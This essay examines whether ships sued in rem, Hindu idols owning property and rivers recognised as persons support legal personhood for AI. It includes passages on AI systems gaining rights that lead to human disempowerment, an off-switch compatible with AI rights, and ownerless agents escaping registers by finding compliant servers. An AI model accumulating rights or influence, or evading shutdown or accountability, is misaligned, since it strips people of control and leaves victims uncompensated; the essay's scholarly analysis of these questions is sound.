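# Ships, Hindu idols and rivers as legal persons in the debate on AI personhood

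## The argument that a legal person needs no mind

A legal person is anything that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties, such as owning property or answering a lawsuit. Today every human being is one. Lawyers call human beings natural persons, because the law recognises their status rather than creating it. Companies, universities, towns and states are juristic persons, which are not human and get their status from a statute, a charter or a court's decision. Courts and legislatures have also treated ships, Hindu idols and a river in New Zealand as persons. Since the 1990s, writers on artificial intelligence have cited these cases to show that an AI system could be a legal person without having a mind.

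*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) repeats the traditional account that Pope Innocent IV introduced the *persona ficta*, a made-up person, in his 1250 commentary on church law to explain how a monastery could hold rights. Innocent added that a monastery has no soul, so its rights differ in kind from those of a human being. The modern fiction theory holds that a juristic person exists only because the law treats something as a person for some purpose. The US Supreme Court expressed this view in 1819, when it described a corporation as "existing only in contemplation of law".

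The fiction theory has rivals. Under the aggregate theory, a company is only a convenient form for its members' dealings with outsiders. Under the realist theory, it is a real thing with a life of its own, which exists before the law recognizes it. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, reviews all three and judges the fiction theory closest to what courts and legislatures actually do. It is also the easiest to extend to AI. If the law's decision is all that makes a juristic person, nothing about a machine's inner workings can disqualify it.

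Suppose a bakery company rents a shop. A director signs the lease, but the company is the tenant. If the director resigns the next morning, the lease stands, and if the rent stops, the landlord sues the company, not the director. Three questions apply here and to the ship, the idol and the river: what holds the rights and duties, who exercises them, and who benefits or pays. The company holds the right to occupy the shop and the duty to pay rent. The director and anyone else the company's rules allow to act exercise that right and carry out that duty on its behalf. The shareholders take the profit if the bread sells. If it doesn't, they lose what they invested, and the landlord may not recover all the rent it is owed.

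Human beings can also hold rights that someone else exercises for them. In *Legal Personhood* (2023), the legal theorist Visa Kurki calls an infant a passive legal person. The infant can own a house or be a party to a contract, but a representative has to administer those rights, and the law does not hold the infant responsible for anything. An adult of sound mind is an active legal person, who administers their own rights and can be held legally responsible.

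The "or" in "rights or duties" matters because an entity can have rights without duties. In 2014 a New York court refused to treat chimpanzees as persons because they could not bear legal duties. Kurki points out that infants would not be persons by that test either. Ecuador's constitution, one of Chesterman's examples, gives nature rights but no duties.

### From ships to machines

The argument from precedent has four steps:

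1. The law treats ships, idols and rivers as legal persons.
2. It does not do so because they think or feel.
3. So a thing can be a legal person without having a mind.
4. So an AI's lack of a mind is no bar to its being a legal person.

One legal person without a mind is enough to refute the claim that every legal person must have a mind. This only removes an objection to AI personhood, but that is very useful to anyone who wants to give an AI some legal standing without waiting for a settled theory of machine consciousness.

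The claim that legal personhood has nothing to do with minds is weaker for the river than for the ship. New Zealand's statute describes the river as a living whole, and Kurki notes that anyone who accepts this description will probably credit the river with interests, and perhaps even with agency. A defender of the argument can reply that the statute applies in the same way even if the judge believes none of this.

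The literature on AI personhood usually starts from *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), by the American law professor Lawrence Solum. Solum covers the precedents in one paragraph, drawn mostly from the legal scholar John Chipman Gray. Roman temples and medieval church buildings held legal rights. A ship can be sued and found "guilty". An Indian court had a lawyer appointed for a family idol when relatives quarrelled over its custody. Solum then turns to Gray's doubts. Gray questioned the point of placing a duty on a thing that can neither understand the law nor act on it. He also held that calling a thing a person is a fiction unless it has "intelligence" and "will", and Solum remarks that these qualities are part of what people dispute about AI. Later writers have relied more heavily on the precedents, which Solum uses only to introduce the question.

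In a footnote, Solum offers an answer to Gray's puzzle about duties. If the law makes a tree liable for the damage done by a falling branch, someone who stands to lose money will call the tree trimmers, so a human carries out the tree's duty.

The article's first test case is whether an AI could serve as a trustee, someone who holds and manages property for another's benefit. American law already allowed corporations to be trustees, so a trustee need not be human. Solum does not regard that as decisive, because a corporation has directors and officers who are. This is a real gap in the argument from precedent. A company has no mind of its own, but there are minds close by, and they do the work. (Another footnote narrows the gap a little: an AI would have owners and programmers, so the contrast with a company may be smaller than it first appears.)

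David Gunkel and Jordan Wales, whom Kurki quotes, make the strongest version of the argument. They say an AI can "unequivocally" be a legal person, because a head of state, a legislature or a court need only decide that it is one. Kurki calls this the Anything-Goes View and rejects it. It is hard to say, for example, what a law would mean if it conferred personhood on the sip of coffee that Kurki took at 5.35 pm on 26 June 2022. Kurki concludes that a legal person must at least have interests, so that things can go well or badly for it. On this view, a statute that calls a river a person is valid law, but the best explanation of its effect may be that something other than the river has become the person. This challenges the first step of the argument and leaves the position of AI uncertain, since Kurki lists sentient beings and organised groups as the main candidates for personhood and AI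 systems as a possible third.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes asking which obligations it would be useful to give each AI system, rather than what an AI really is. It draws on Elinor Ostrom's work on property, which treats ownership as a bundle of rights that a community can divide. A farmer, for example, may have the right to use a field but not to sell it. The paper argues that personhood can be divided in the same way. A society could make an AI liable to sanctions without giving it a vote, or let it enter contracts without deciding whether it is conscious. The AI would still need a stable name under which others can find it and hold it to its obligations. Companies have a registration for this, and an AI might have an entry in a register or a cryptographic key.

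Leibo and colleagues use the ship to illustrate the obligations in the bundle that an entity owes to people. They imagine an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm when there is no one to sue. Courts faced a similar problem with distant and evasive shipowners, and maritime law lets them seize the ship. A court could likewise seize the AI's working capital or "arrest" its software. The river illustrates the obligations that people owe to the entity. The example is an AI trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and messages, which advises her family for decades until the great-grandchildren regard it as an ancestor they have a duty to look after.

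### What would it be for?

Chesterman accepts the precedents and accepts that a state could make an AI a legal person. Chesterman's objection, restated in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), is that although most legal systems could do this, none has to, and for now all should refrain. Idaho and Utah have already passed statutes against AI personhood, as Liebman (2026) records in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*.

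So the four steps need a further premise about purpose. Chesterman distinguishes instrumental reasons for making something a legal person, which concern what the status will achieve, from inherent reasons, which concern what the thing deserves. A company is a legal person for instrumental reasons, such as encouraging people to invest. Anyone who cites ships or companies to argue for AI personhood therefore has to say what that personhood is supposed to achieve and show that it would achieve it.

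The usual reason given for AI personhood is accountability, but Chesterman thinks personhood could easily weaken it. A court can award damages only against someone who is able to own property. If a self-driving car were its own legal person, the manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to collect from the car, which owns nothing. Firms would then have a reason to shift their risks onto such persons. They can already do this with subsidiaries, but the law allows limited liability to encourage investment, and judges can set it aside when someone abuses it. Solum's gap between corporations and AI also remains, since a corporation consists of human beings and acts through them, whereas human beings only make an AI. Chesterman would rather require traceable code, strict duties of oversight, and money set aside to cover harm.

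Those remedies all need a maker or an owner whom a court can reach, and the system that Leibo and colleagues describe has neither. Chesterman's 2020 article concedes that new legal persons might fill a real gap in liability, but insists that such gaps are "often overstated" and that producers and users would be more likely to benefit. The disagreement is largely about how many AI systems will run with no traceable human behind them, and how many of those will have assets worth seizing. The case for personhood on these grounds is weak for a chatbot sold by a large company, but stronger for an agent built from open-source code that pays its own bills and has savings.

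### Persons the law makes and persons it finds

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, object instead to the word "person", which they say covers two mutually exclusive statuses. The law creates some persons, such as corporations. They call these persons fictional, from a Latin verb for making, but don't mean that they are imaginary, since a corporation is as real as money. The law only recognises other persons, because they already existed and had a nature that calls for rights. Human beings are the standard case.

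They classify all the odd precedents as created legal persons or leave them off the list. In their view, a lawsuit against a ship lets a court deal with property whose owner is absent or unknown, but gives the ship no standing. An idol's personhood rearranges the rights and duties of the people who look after it. They also argue that the legal person in a river case is strictly an organisation of human beings with duties concerning the river, because a legislature can abolish a legal person by decree but cannot abolish a river.

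The two statuses also carry different rights. A court can look behind a company to the people who run it, or dissolve it, and the company's rights in the meantime depend on public policy. The right to life, due process and freedom from slavery don't depend on policy in this way, and international law leaves a state very little room to withdraw a human being's standing as a person. "Giving rights to AI" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean creating a person and assigning it whatever rights suit us, or recognising an individual and asking what that individual is owed. Alexander and colleagues add that the first status can't turn into the second, because a company never becomes a natural person, however many rights it is given.

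If Alexander and colleagues are right, the argument from precedent shows only that created persons need no mind. On that view, the arrest of a ship cannot establish an AI's right not to be deleted. Alexander and colleagues would keep present systems as objects, but they tentatively favour recognising some future, sufficiently human-like systems as non-fictional persons. They argue that this would make the law as a whole more coherent, and they do not rely on ships or idols to support it.

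Leibo and colleagues had rejected the division a month earlier, as "a relic of the search for essences". They hold that communities confer every kind of personhood, including that of humans, and that research can explain why communities do so but cannot discover who really qualifies. History gives them some support, since for centuries the law denied slaves and married women full personhood even though they were human. Alexander and colleagues can reply that the law was failing to recognise people who were already persons. They cite slavery, which treated people partly as persons and partly as objects, as proof of how badly a hybrid status works.

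The pragmatists settle such disputes with a test from William James, which is whether the distinction makes a practical difference. This one does, because a legislature can wind up a company but may not do the same to a citizen. The division therefore seems to survive on pragmatic grounds, if only as a difference in how firmly an entity holds its rights. Leibo and colleagues could write that firmness into a bundle whenever they thought it useful, but they would need a reason to do so for an AI, and the example of the ship does not give them one.

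Hoel and Aguirre oppose recognising AI systems as either natural or juristic persons. They argue that recognition as a natural person requires a unified and lasting consciousness with real joys and pains. Present neural networks, they argue, probably have no consciousness, and any they did have would be the wrong kind, especially as AI systems increasingly run in swarms. They expect juristic personhood to end in human disempowerment, because an AI that runs a company inherits the company's rights and can use them to press for more. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, notes that these rights include spending money to influence elections.

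In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) disagree with them about the loss of control. Alexander and Simon argue that US law could require an off-switch even in an AI with fundamental rights, as long as the switch suspends the system reversibly and preserves its weights and state. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify.

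## Ships sued in their own name

When one ship runs down another, the owners of the damaged ship can sue in two ways. An action in personam is a lawsuit against a person, usually the company that owns the ship at fault, and a defendant who loses has to pay out of everything it owns. An action in rem is a lawsuit against the ship itself. Corcione (2013), in *Bring the vessel to court*, quotes the English judge George Jessel, who said in 1881 that "you get your judgment against the ship without a single person being named". This is useful when the owner is a company on the other side of the world, because the ship eventually has to come into port.

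A collision creates a maritime lien, a claim on the ship that exists from the moment of impact, before anyone has gone to court. The claimant doesn't need possession of the ship, and if the owner sells it, the lien remains on the ship even if the buyer didn't know about the collision. A claimant who waits too long can lose the lien. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Civil Admiralty Jurisdiction* lists three other important kinds of lien: for salvage, for wages and for money that the captain has spent on the ship's behalf. Many other claims, such as an unpaid bill for supplies, create no lien. Statutes allow an action in rem for these too, but the claimant generally has to show that someone connected with the ship is personally liable.

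Next, the claimant serves the court papers on the ship and asks the court to arrest it. Once the ship is arrested, nobody may move it. An idle ship earns nothing, so owners usually come to court to defend the case. If the owner puts up security for the claim, the court releases the ship. In England, an owner who appears also submits personally to the court's jurisdiction. If that owner is found liable, the claimant can also collect the whole judgment from the owner's other property.

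If nobody comes forward, the court can sell the ship. The buyer takes it free of every earlier claim, as *Admiralty Jurisdiction (Part 2)* explains, and those claims pass to the money from the sale. The court pays them in order of priority, and a lender with a mortgage on the ship can join the case to protect its place in that order. Once the money runs out, the remaining claimants get nothing more from this lawsuit.

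### When the ship is liable and its owner is not

Suing a ship rather than its owner usually makes little difference, since the owner loses money either way. But American courts have held that even when the law would not hold the owner liable, the ship can still be liable, because the ship itself is the wrongdoer. Lawyers call this doctrine personification.

The classic case is the US Supreme Court's *The China*, from the December term of 1868. On 15 July 1863 the British steamship China, leaving New York for Liverpool, sank the brig Kentucky just outside Sandy Hook. A local pilot was directing the China, and the pilot's gross mismanagement alone caused the collision. New York law required foreign ships to take a licensed pilot, and a captain who refused one still had to pay the fee. The China's owners argued that it was unjust to make them pay for the mistakes of a pilot the state had forced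 on them.

The court agreed that the law had compelled the owners to take the pilot, but still held the ship liable. The owners relied on the ordinary law of employers and employees, under which an employer answers for the people it has chosen. Justice Swayne replied that the ship's liability came instead from the commercial customs of the Middle Ages. Under those customs, the claim was primarily against the ship, and an owner could escape it by abandoning the ship to the creditors. Swayne also gave practical reasons, which carry at least as much weight. A pilot would often be unable to pay for a sunken ship, so victims who could sue only the pilot would be most likely to go without compensation when their losses were greatest. The pilot also worked for the ship's benefit and at the owner's expense.

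The US Supreme Court decided the matching case, *Homer Ramsdell Transportation Company v. La Compagnie Générale Transatlantique*, in 1901. In December 1892 the French steamer La Bretagne, also leaving New York under a compulsory pilot, hit a pier and did more than $13,000 of damage. Again the pilot alone was at fault. But the damage was on land, which at the time put it outside maritime law, so the pier's owner had to sue the shipping company in personam, and lost. La Bretagne's owners paid nothing for the same kind of mistake that had cost the China's owners a great deal, because the two lawsuits were of different kinds. English judges would have let both owners off, because in England a ship was not liable in such a case unless its owner was.

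In an older case the ship was liable to punishment as well. The brig Malek Adhel left New York in June 1840 on an ordinary trading voyage, with a cannon on board. The captain, Joseph Nunez, used it to stop several passing vessels. He made one crew hand over their navigational clock and another pay $20 for the shot he had fired at them. A US warship seized the brig in Brazil. The government admitted that the owners had neither authorised nor contemplated any of this. Justice Story held in the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844) that the owners still lost the brig under a piracy statute, but kept the cargo because the statute did not mention it.

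Story explained that courts treat the vessel as the offender because nothing else would suppress such offences or secure compensation for the victims. The opinion also quotes Chief Justice John Marshall, who had granted in an earlier case that "inanimate matter can commit no offence" but added that the crew sets the ship in motion and the captain speaks for it. So both judges treated a ship as guilty because of what the people on board had done with it, without crediting it with a mind.

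Suppose a cargo ship, the Marigold, does $15 million of damage in an American port, and a compulsory pilot is wholly to blame. Under the rule in *The China*, the victims can have the ship arrested. The owner does not appear, and the court sells the Marigold for $10 million. Costs and higher-ranking claims take $1 million, so the victims get $9 million, leaving them $6 million short. Suing the owner in personam would have brought them nothing. If the owner had sold the Marigold to an innocent buyer before the arrest, the victims would still get their $9 million, and the buyer would lose the ship.

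If the owner's own captain was to blame, the owner is personally liable, and the victims can try to recover the missing $6 million from its other ships and its bank accounts. But an 1851 statute, which the US Supreme Court applied in *Norwich Company v. Wright*, may limit what they recover. If the collision happened without the owner's "privity or knowledge", the owner must pay no more than the value of its interest in the ship plus the freight, which is the fee for carrying the cargo. If the Marigold was earning $500,000 in freight on that voyage, its owner could limit its liability to $10.5 million.

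### Is the ship really the defendant?

The rival explanation, called the procedural theory, is that the defendant is really the owner and that arresting the ship is only a way to bring the owner to court. The theory has some historical support, because English maritime courts originally arrested property to deal with defendants who refused to appear. It also fits the rule that an owner who does appear becomes personally answerable.

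The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, adopted this theory in *The Indian Grace (No 2)*. The case is usually dated 1998, as in the law reports, but Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Republic of India v India Steamship Co Ltd* dates the decision to 16 October 1997. The Indian Grace was carrying artillery shells from Sweden to India when a fire broke out in the hold, and 51 shells ended up overboard. The Indian government sued the shipping company in India over those shells, worth about £9,000, and won. It then brought an action in rem in England for damage to the whole cargo. An English statute bars a second lawsuit between the same parties on a claim already won. The government argued that the parties were different because it had first sued a company and was now suing a ship.

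The trial judge accepted this, but the Court of Appeal and the House of Lords did not. Lord Steyn said that the idea of a ship as a defendant "was always a fiction", and compared it to scaffolding that comes down when a building is finished. The fiction had once helped the maritime courts defend and enlarge their jurisdiction, but they no longer needed it.

Lord Steyn expressly left maritime liens aside, and the procedural theory has trouble explaining them. The theory holds that the real defendant is the owner, but a lien lets a claimant take the ship from someone who bought it after a collision and owes nothing. Corcione thinks the House of Lords failed to account for this, and points out that its decision binds no court outside England. Corcione also thinks the theory cannot explain why a claimant may arrest a different ship with the same owner, as the Indian government did when it arrested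 the Indian Endurance. That looks more like a problem for personification, because the Indian Endurance had not damaged the shells, and the obvious reason to arrest it was to reach the company that owned both ships.

English judges still look past the ship to its owner. Lloyd-Jones and Hamblen (2024), in *Argentum Exploration Ltd v Republic of South Africa*, quote Lord Wilberforce's view that an action in rem against a ship, once it gets beyond the first stages, is also an action in personam against the owner. In that case, a salvage company brought its claim against 2,364 bars of silver it had recovered from a liner that a Japanese submarine sank in 1942. Claimants can also sue freight, or the money left over from a court's sale of a ship.

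Being able to bring an action in rem against a thing doesn't show that the thing is a legal person. Someone can bring one against a silver bar or the proceeds of a sale, and it would be odd to call either a person. The argument from precedent also depends on the American doctrine that the ship itself did wrong, and Corcione reports that the United States is now virtually alone in keeping that doctrine.

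*In Defense of Unpopular Virtues* (Davies 2000) argues that the Americans have the better rule, at least for contracts to carry cargo. A ship's owner often has somebody else operate it, and the operator may issue the bills of lading, the documents that record the cargo and the terms for carrying it. Once the ship is loaded, US law assumes that the ship has ratified those bills, whoever issued them. If someone then breaks the contract, the cargo's owner can sue the ship, even if the shipowner was never a party to the contract. Critics object to this result, but Davies thinks it efficient because it places liability on those best able to determine where it should properly lie. Presumably these are the owner and the operator, who can divide the risk in their own contract, while the cargo's owner may not know which of them to blame. This is a good argument for the rule, but it is based on how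 people run ships, not on any quality of the ship.

Even in American law, a ship has very few of the attributes of a legal person. It can be liable, but it owns nothing. In a 1902 opinion that Corcione quotes, the Supreme Court did say that a ship can make contracts and sue on them, but only "in the name of her owner". The captain and crew act for the ship at sea, and the owner defends it in court. Victims are paid from the sale of the ship itself, so the loss falls on the owner, or on whoever has bought the ship since.

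### Arresting an AI agent

The ownerless AI that Leibo and colleagues propose to arrest could be one whose owner has died, or an agent built on open-source code from contributors all over the world, where a victim could not trace the harm to any one contributor. If such an agent manipulated a market, there might be nobody to sue in personam. An action in rem helps because it can begin without a named owner. The salvage company in the silver case brought the bars to England believing they belonged to the British government, and later accepted that South Africa owned them.

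The proposal depends on the American theory, though. If arrest is only a way to reach an owner, it does nothing when there is no owner to reach. (Truly ownerless agents may also be rarer than the example suggests. When people die, their property normally passes to their heirs or, if there are none, to the state. An owner whom nobody can identify is probably the more common problem.)

Even the American cases depend on there being people on board. The US Supreme Court said that the only question in a collision case is whether the ship was "in fault", and it decided this by looking at how the pilot had steered. Marshall's ship could commit an offence because a crew moved it. An autonomous agent has no crew whose carelessness a judge could attribute to it. A court would need a standard that the ship cases don't contain, perhaps one that compares the agent's behaviour with that of a well-designed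 agent.

Arrest works against a ship because the ship is in one place and stops trading when a court orders it to stay in port. Software can run in several countries at once, so a court that seizes one copy may leave the others working. Maritime law also allows the arrest of another ship with the same owner as the one that did the damage, but this relies on tracing both ships to an owner who is liable, and in the software's case there is no such owner.

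A ship is also worth arresting because a court can sell it. If an agent runs on code that anyone can download for free, a court could not find a buyer for the code, and victims could be paid only if the agent had money of its own. Seizing that money seems the more useful half of the proposal, but the ship is not a sufficient precedent for it, because the agent would have to be able to own things.

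Besides identifying each agent, the register that Leibo and colleagues suggest could require a deposit for listing and remove any agent that failed to pay for the harm it caused. If banks and server companies refused to deal with unlisted agents, removal would hurt an agent that had to pay its own bills, however many copies of it existed. An agent would escape these consequences if it could find a server company willing to ignore the register.

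Deposits also have a weakness, which Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank analyses in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Zucca treats personhood for AI as a grant of limited liability, like that of a company's shareholders. Since creating another entity costs almost nothing, an owner can split one business among many entities, each with very little money. Suppose each agent needs a $50,000 deposit to register. An owner with $1 million could put it all behind one agent, or run 20 agents with $50,000 each. If one of the 20 does $1 million of damage, the victim gets $50,000 and the other 19 keep operating. Shipowners can similarly put each ship in its own company, but each company still has a ship that the court can sell.

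The second problem is that many agents run on the same model. A single defect could make all 20 fail on the same day, so spreading the risk among them gives little protection. Zucca compares the arrangement to securitization, in which a lender bundles loans together and sells the right to the repayments. The model's developer is like the lender and the victims are like the investors, except that the victims cannot price the risk they carry. Regulators make a securitizing lender keep at least 5% of the risk, though for a different purpose. Zucca finds that an AI developer would take efficient care only if it had to bear nearly all of the loss that the agents' deployers cannot pay. If outsiders cannot observe its safety work, it would have to bear the full harm that its defects cause.

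Copying the capital rules for insurers would not be enough either. Those rules require enough money to survive all but the worst 0.5% of outcomes, and a rule of this kind can leave a company with almost no incentive to prevent a rare failure that hits every agent at once. Zucca would instead add up the liabilities of all entities under common control, make developers liable for defects in their models, and require developers to hold capital to pay for those defects.

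The first of these remedies resembles the arrest of a sister ship and, like it, works only if someone controls the entities. The second may reach further. An agent's deployer might be dead or anonymous while the company that trained the underlying model is still in business and has far more money than the agent. The victims would then do better to sue the company in personam, though there is no such company to sue if scattered volunteers wrote the code.

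## Hindu idols that own property

Unlike a ship, a Hindu idol can own land, houses and money under long-standing Indian case law. The leading case began when three brothers in Calcutta disagreed about whether one of them could take the family's idol to his own home.

Mutty Lal Mullick, their grandfather, had consecrated the idol in a room of the family house. When he died in 1846, he left 600 rupees a month for its worship. His widow looked after the worship until their adopted son, Jadulal, took over at 20. Jadulal later built a hall of worship between two adjoining family houses, and in 1888 he signed a deed dedicating the premises to the idol. Under the deed, nobody could move the idol unless the family first gave it another home worth at least as much.

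Jadulal's three sons divided his estate and took turns being in charge of the worship for a year. Two of them got the houses beside the hall. The second son, Pramatha, received money to build a house, and he moved the idol there for his turns in 1911 and 1914. In 1917 his brother Pradyumna, who had since come of age, objected that the deed forbade this.

The High Court in Calcutta heard the case twice, and its appeal judges reversed the first decision. The last appeal produced the Privy Council's *Pramatha Nath Mullick v. Pradyumna Kumar Mullick And Anr* (1925). The Privy Council sat in London and was then the highest court for British India. (The legal database Indian Kanoon files the judgment as the Bombay High Court's *Pramatha Nath Mullick vs Pradyumna Kumar Mullick* (1925), but Lord Shaw, who wrote it, states in the second paragraph that the appeal came from Calcutta.)

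### The will of the idol

A lawyer had argued in Calcutta that the idol was Jadulal's property, so he could fix its place for ever. When pressed, the lawyer accepted that Jadulal could also have thrown the family's idols into the river. The Privy Council rejected this argument. Lord Shaw described a Hindu idol as a "juristic entity" that can sue and be sued, and considered this so well settled that he did not need to cite authorities. Jadulal's deed had therefore given the idol a building, but had not disposed of the idol itself, which he had no right to dispose of.

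An idol needs a human being to act for it. This person, the shebait, serves the idol and manages its property. The office normally passes to the founder's heirs. Lord Shaw compared the shebait's powers to those of someone who manages an estate for an infant heir, so the idol is in much the same position as the infant whom Kurki calls a passive legal person. A shebait may not destroy or degrade the idol, but can sometimes give it away. In an earlier case that Lord Shaw discussed, a family could no longer pay for the worship because the endowed land earned too little, so the family gave the idol to relatives who would continue the worship. The court approved because the whole family had agreed and the transfer was in the idol's interests.

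Lord Shaw then considered the clause in the deed against moving the idol. He reasoned that the idol's own "will" about where it should live deserved respect, and that the shebait expressed this will. He cited an older remark by Lord Hobhouse that a god, "or those who speak for him on earth", need not take up a gift. In practice, the judges would examine the shebait's decision, asking whether the move was part of a proper administration of the worship and whether the family could still worship reverently afterwards.

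All three brothers were shebaits, and they disagreed. Each was also defending his own rights, and nobody in the case represented only the idol, although the result might affect it deeply. The Privy Council therefore wanted the idol to appear through a "disinterested next friend", whom the High Court would appoint to conduct its side of the lawsuit. It also wanted the women of the family to join the case, because they had a right to worship but could not be shebaits. It set aside both Calcutta decisions and sent the case back for the High Court to draw up a scheme of worship.

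### Who owns a gift to a god?

Suppose a widow gives a shop to her family's god, so that the rent will pay for flowers, food and a priest. If the manager of the worship owned the shop, he could sell it, his creditors could seize it, and his children would inherit it. If the worshippers owned it, a court would have to decide who counted as a worshipper, and any of them might ask for a share. The law avoids these problems by naming the god as the owner, which doesn't require the god to do anything. The shop is then not part of any person's estate, and a manager who spends the rent on himself is taking money that belongs to the god.

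A trust could serve part of the same purpose. The 1888 deed created one, under which Jadulal and his heirs held the building for the idol's use. But a private trust normally needs a beneficiary on whose behalf somebody can sue the trustee, and here the beneficiary is the idol.

Hindu scholars recognized the difficulty of treating gods as property owners long before the British arrived. Medhatithi, a commentator who probably lived between the ninth and eleventh centuries, pointed out that gods do not spend wealth as they please and are not seen protecting it. Someone else has to spend and protect it for them, and the law must specify who that is and what limits apply.

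An idol can owe tax as well as own property. In *Yogendra Nath Naskar* (1969), the Supreme Court of India held that the tax authorities could treat a Hindu deity as an "individual" and assess its income through its shebaits. The tax comes out of the endowment and leaves less for worship, so in effect it is paid by the priests and worshippers the money would otherwise have supported.

People also benefit from what an idol owns. In 2011 officials inventoried the vaults under the Padmanabhaswamy temple in Kerala and found gold chains 18 feet long and coins from Napoleon's time. Some people wanted to spend the treasure on hospitals and universities, while others insisted that it belonged to the deity. In 2020 the Supreme Court confirmed the former royal family's rights as the deity's guardians. Whoever manages such a treasure, the deity can't spend it. People can use it to run the temple or keep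 it for later generations.

The Supreme Court's Ayodhya judgment of 2019 addressed what exactly the juristic person is. Hindus and Muslims both claimed a site where many Hindus believe the god Ram was born, and where a mosque had stood until a crowd demolished it in 1992. The plaintiffs in one of the lawsuits included the deity and the birthplace. The court accepted the deity, but not the land, as a juristic person, partly because land that was a person could not belong to any rival claimant. It gave the site to the Hindu side, under a trust that the government would set up.

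The court placed legal personality in the pious purpose of the person who makes the gift. The idol is the visible form of that purpose, so the endowment survives if the idol is stolen or destroyed. This is sensible because otherwise a thief could leave a large estate without an owner by stealing the idol. But it makes the idol a stranger precedent for AI than it first appears, because the law protects a donor's plan for the property and uses the idol to give that plan a name and a place, without finding the object itself fit to own things.

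This status has limits. At Sabarimala, a hill temple in Kerala, the deity Ayyappan is a lifelong celibate, and the temple shut out women between the ages of ten and fifty. When the Supreme Court heard a challenge to the ban in 2018, the lawyer J. Sai Deepak argued that Ayyappan, as a juristic person, had constitutional rights, including a right to privacy that protected his celibacy. The court struck down the ban. Four of the five judges did not address Deepak's argument, and the fifth, Justice Chandrachud, rejected it in a few paragraphs, saying that a deity may be a juristic person for certain purposes without having constitutional rights. The case gives little support to the hope that owning property would be a first step towards wider rights for AI, since Ayyappan did not win a right to privacy even though Indian deities have been able to own property for well over a century.

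### What worshippers believe

Many worshippers would not agree with the argument from precedent's premise that idols are legal persons without minds. In his 1925 judgment, Lord Shaw quoted an Indian judge's account of how priests and families bring a consecrated image food, change its clothes and put it to bed, as a servant would look after the master of a house. Some schools of Hindu philosophy hold that gods are real, sentient beings who can be pleased and can respond, but Medhatithi's school generally took them to be hypothetical, something a person has to posit to perform a sacrifice.

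The law of idols applies in the same way whether or not anyone is present in the image. A judge can decide whether a shebait, who manages the idol's property, misused the rent without settling that question, and the argument from precedent requires nothing more. Many of the donors believed they were giving property to somebody, so Indian law doesn't show people knowingly giving it to a mindless lump of metal.

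Kurki separates two ways of describing such arrangements, from inside the belief and from outside it. If a community believes that a rock has a soul and appoints priests to speak for it, a lawyer explaining the priests' duties may have to talk as if the rock had a will. An outsider who doesn't believe in the rock's soul can accept all of those duties and still deny that the rock is a person. But the legal theorist Raimo Siltala, whom Kurki quotes, thinks that a priesthood or other guardian to express the supposed will is enough to make something a person. If Siltala is right, an AI, or nearly anything else, would be a person if somebody were appointed to speak for it.

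### The shebait's second set of books

Kurki's *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019) denies that idols are legal persons, whatever a court or legislature may declare. Kurki's reason is that only a being of ultimate value, one that matters for its own sake, can hold claim-rights (rights that put somebody else under a duty), with some exceptions for groups and their projects. Unlike a baby, a carved image doesn't matter in this way, at least if no deity is present in it.

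But somebody must hold the rights to the temple's land. Kurki's solution is the legal platform, a named bundle of rights and duties that the law keeps apart from other bundles. If Mary sets up a company with herself as the only member, she controls two platforms, "Mary" and "Mary Inc." She can lose her house over a contract she signs as Mary, but normally not over the debts of Mary Inc. Kurki sees Mary Inc. as a second name under which Mary does business, not as a second person. In the same way, Kurki would attribute the idol's platform to its human administrator, the shebait. The shebait would have a house and a bank account on one platform and look after the temple's shop on another.

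The 1925 case is awkward for this view. The Privy Council asked for a next friend because the shebaits' interests might differ from the idol's, and it is odd to protect a platform from the people it belongs to. Kurki could reply that the platform belongs to the office rather than to whoever holds it. The chapter makes a similar point about a foundation that exists to preserve an old manuscript. Its board members may not care about the manuscript, but while in office they have an interest in doing the job without interference, and that interest passes to their successors. This answer seems workable, although an "administrator" who is no particular person seems almost as abstract as the idol.

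The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that American company law already allows a company with no human beings in it. The founder of a limited liability company signs an agreement that the company will do whatever a certain program decides, abolishes the board, and then withdraws. A model statute gives a company without members 90 days before it must close, but Bayern thinks the founder can waive that limit in advance. Kurki treats this arrangement as a thought experiment and doesn't vouch for Bayern's reading of the law.

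Kurki imagines an unpopular property tycoon who wants to raise the value of his land in a district where nobody will deal with him. He funds a company, AI Inc., whose purpose is to promote business in the district, and uses Bayern's method to leave an AI in sole control of it. Elisabeth then signs a contract under which she owes $5,000 to AI Inc., not to the tycoon, who gains from the company's success only as much as any other landowner there. The company has no shareholders or directors. Kurki could assign the idol's rights to a human administrator, but AI Inc. doesn't have one.

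Kurki concludes that the AI itself would be the legal person. It would hold the right to Elisabeth's money as the company's administrator, much as a board member would, and would not need to be valuable for its own sake. It would still be a legal person if a programming error led it to use the company in ways that harmed everyone, as long as the courts kept enforcing its contracts. Kurki adds that a legal system that allowed this would probably be making a moral mistake.

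All this depends on the founder actually giving up control. Kurki compares a bank's AI-run subsidiary to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave-owner allowed a slave to trade with. The slave could make contracts, and the owner was liable only up to the value of the fund but could take the fund back at any time. The subsidiary is likewise an extension of the bank.

Kurki therefore asks both how separate the property in any such arrangement is from everyone else's and how far the arrangement can make decisions without supervision. An idol has its own property but makes no decisions, while a bank's trading program makes decisions faster than any person could but trades only with the bank's property. AI Inc. would have its own property and be able to act without supervision.

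### An owner that can act

The historian Yuval Noah Harari brought gods into the debate at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. The Christian Post reports that he listed them with corporations and rivers as things that countries have recognised as legal persons. TeamDay's *Yuval Noah Harari*, a summary of the talk, adds that an AI, unlike them, can actually function as a legal person. Harari meant this as a warning, and Future of Citizenship's *Yuval Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood* interprets the talk as a call to prohibit the status everywhere.

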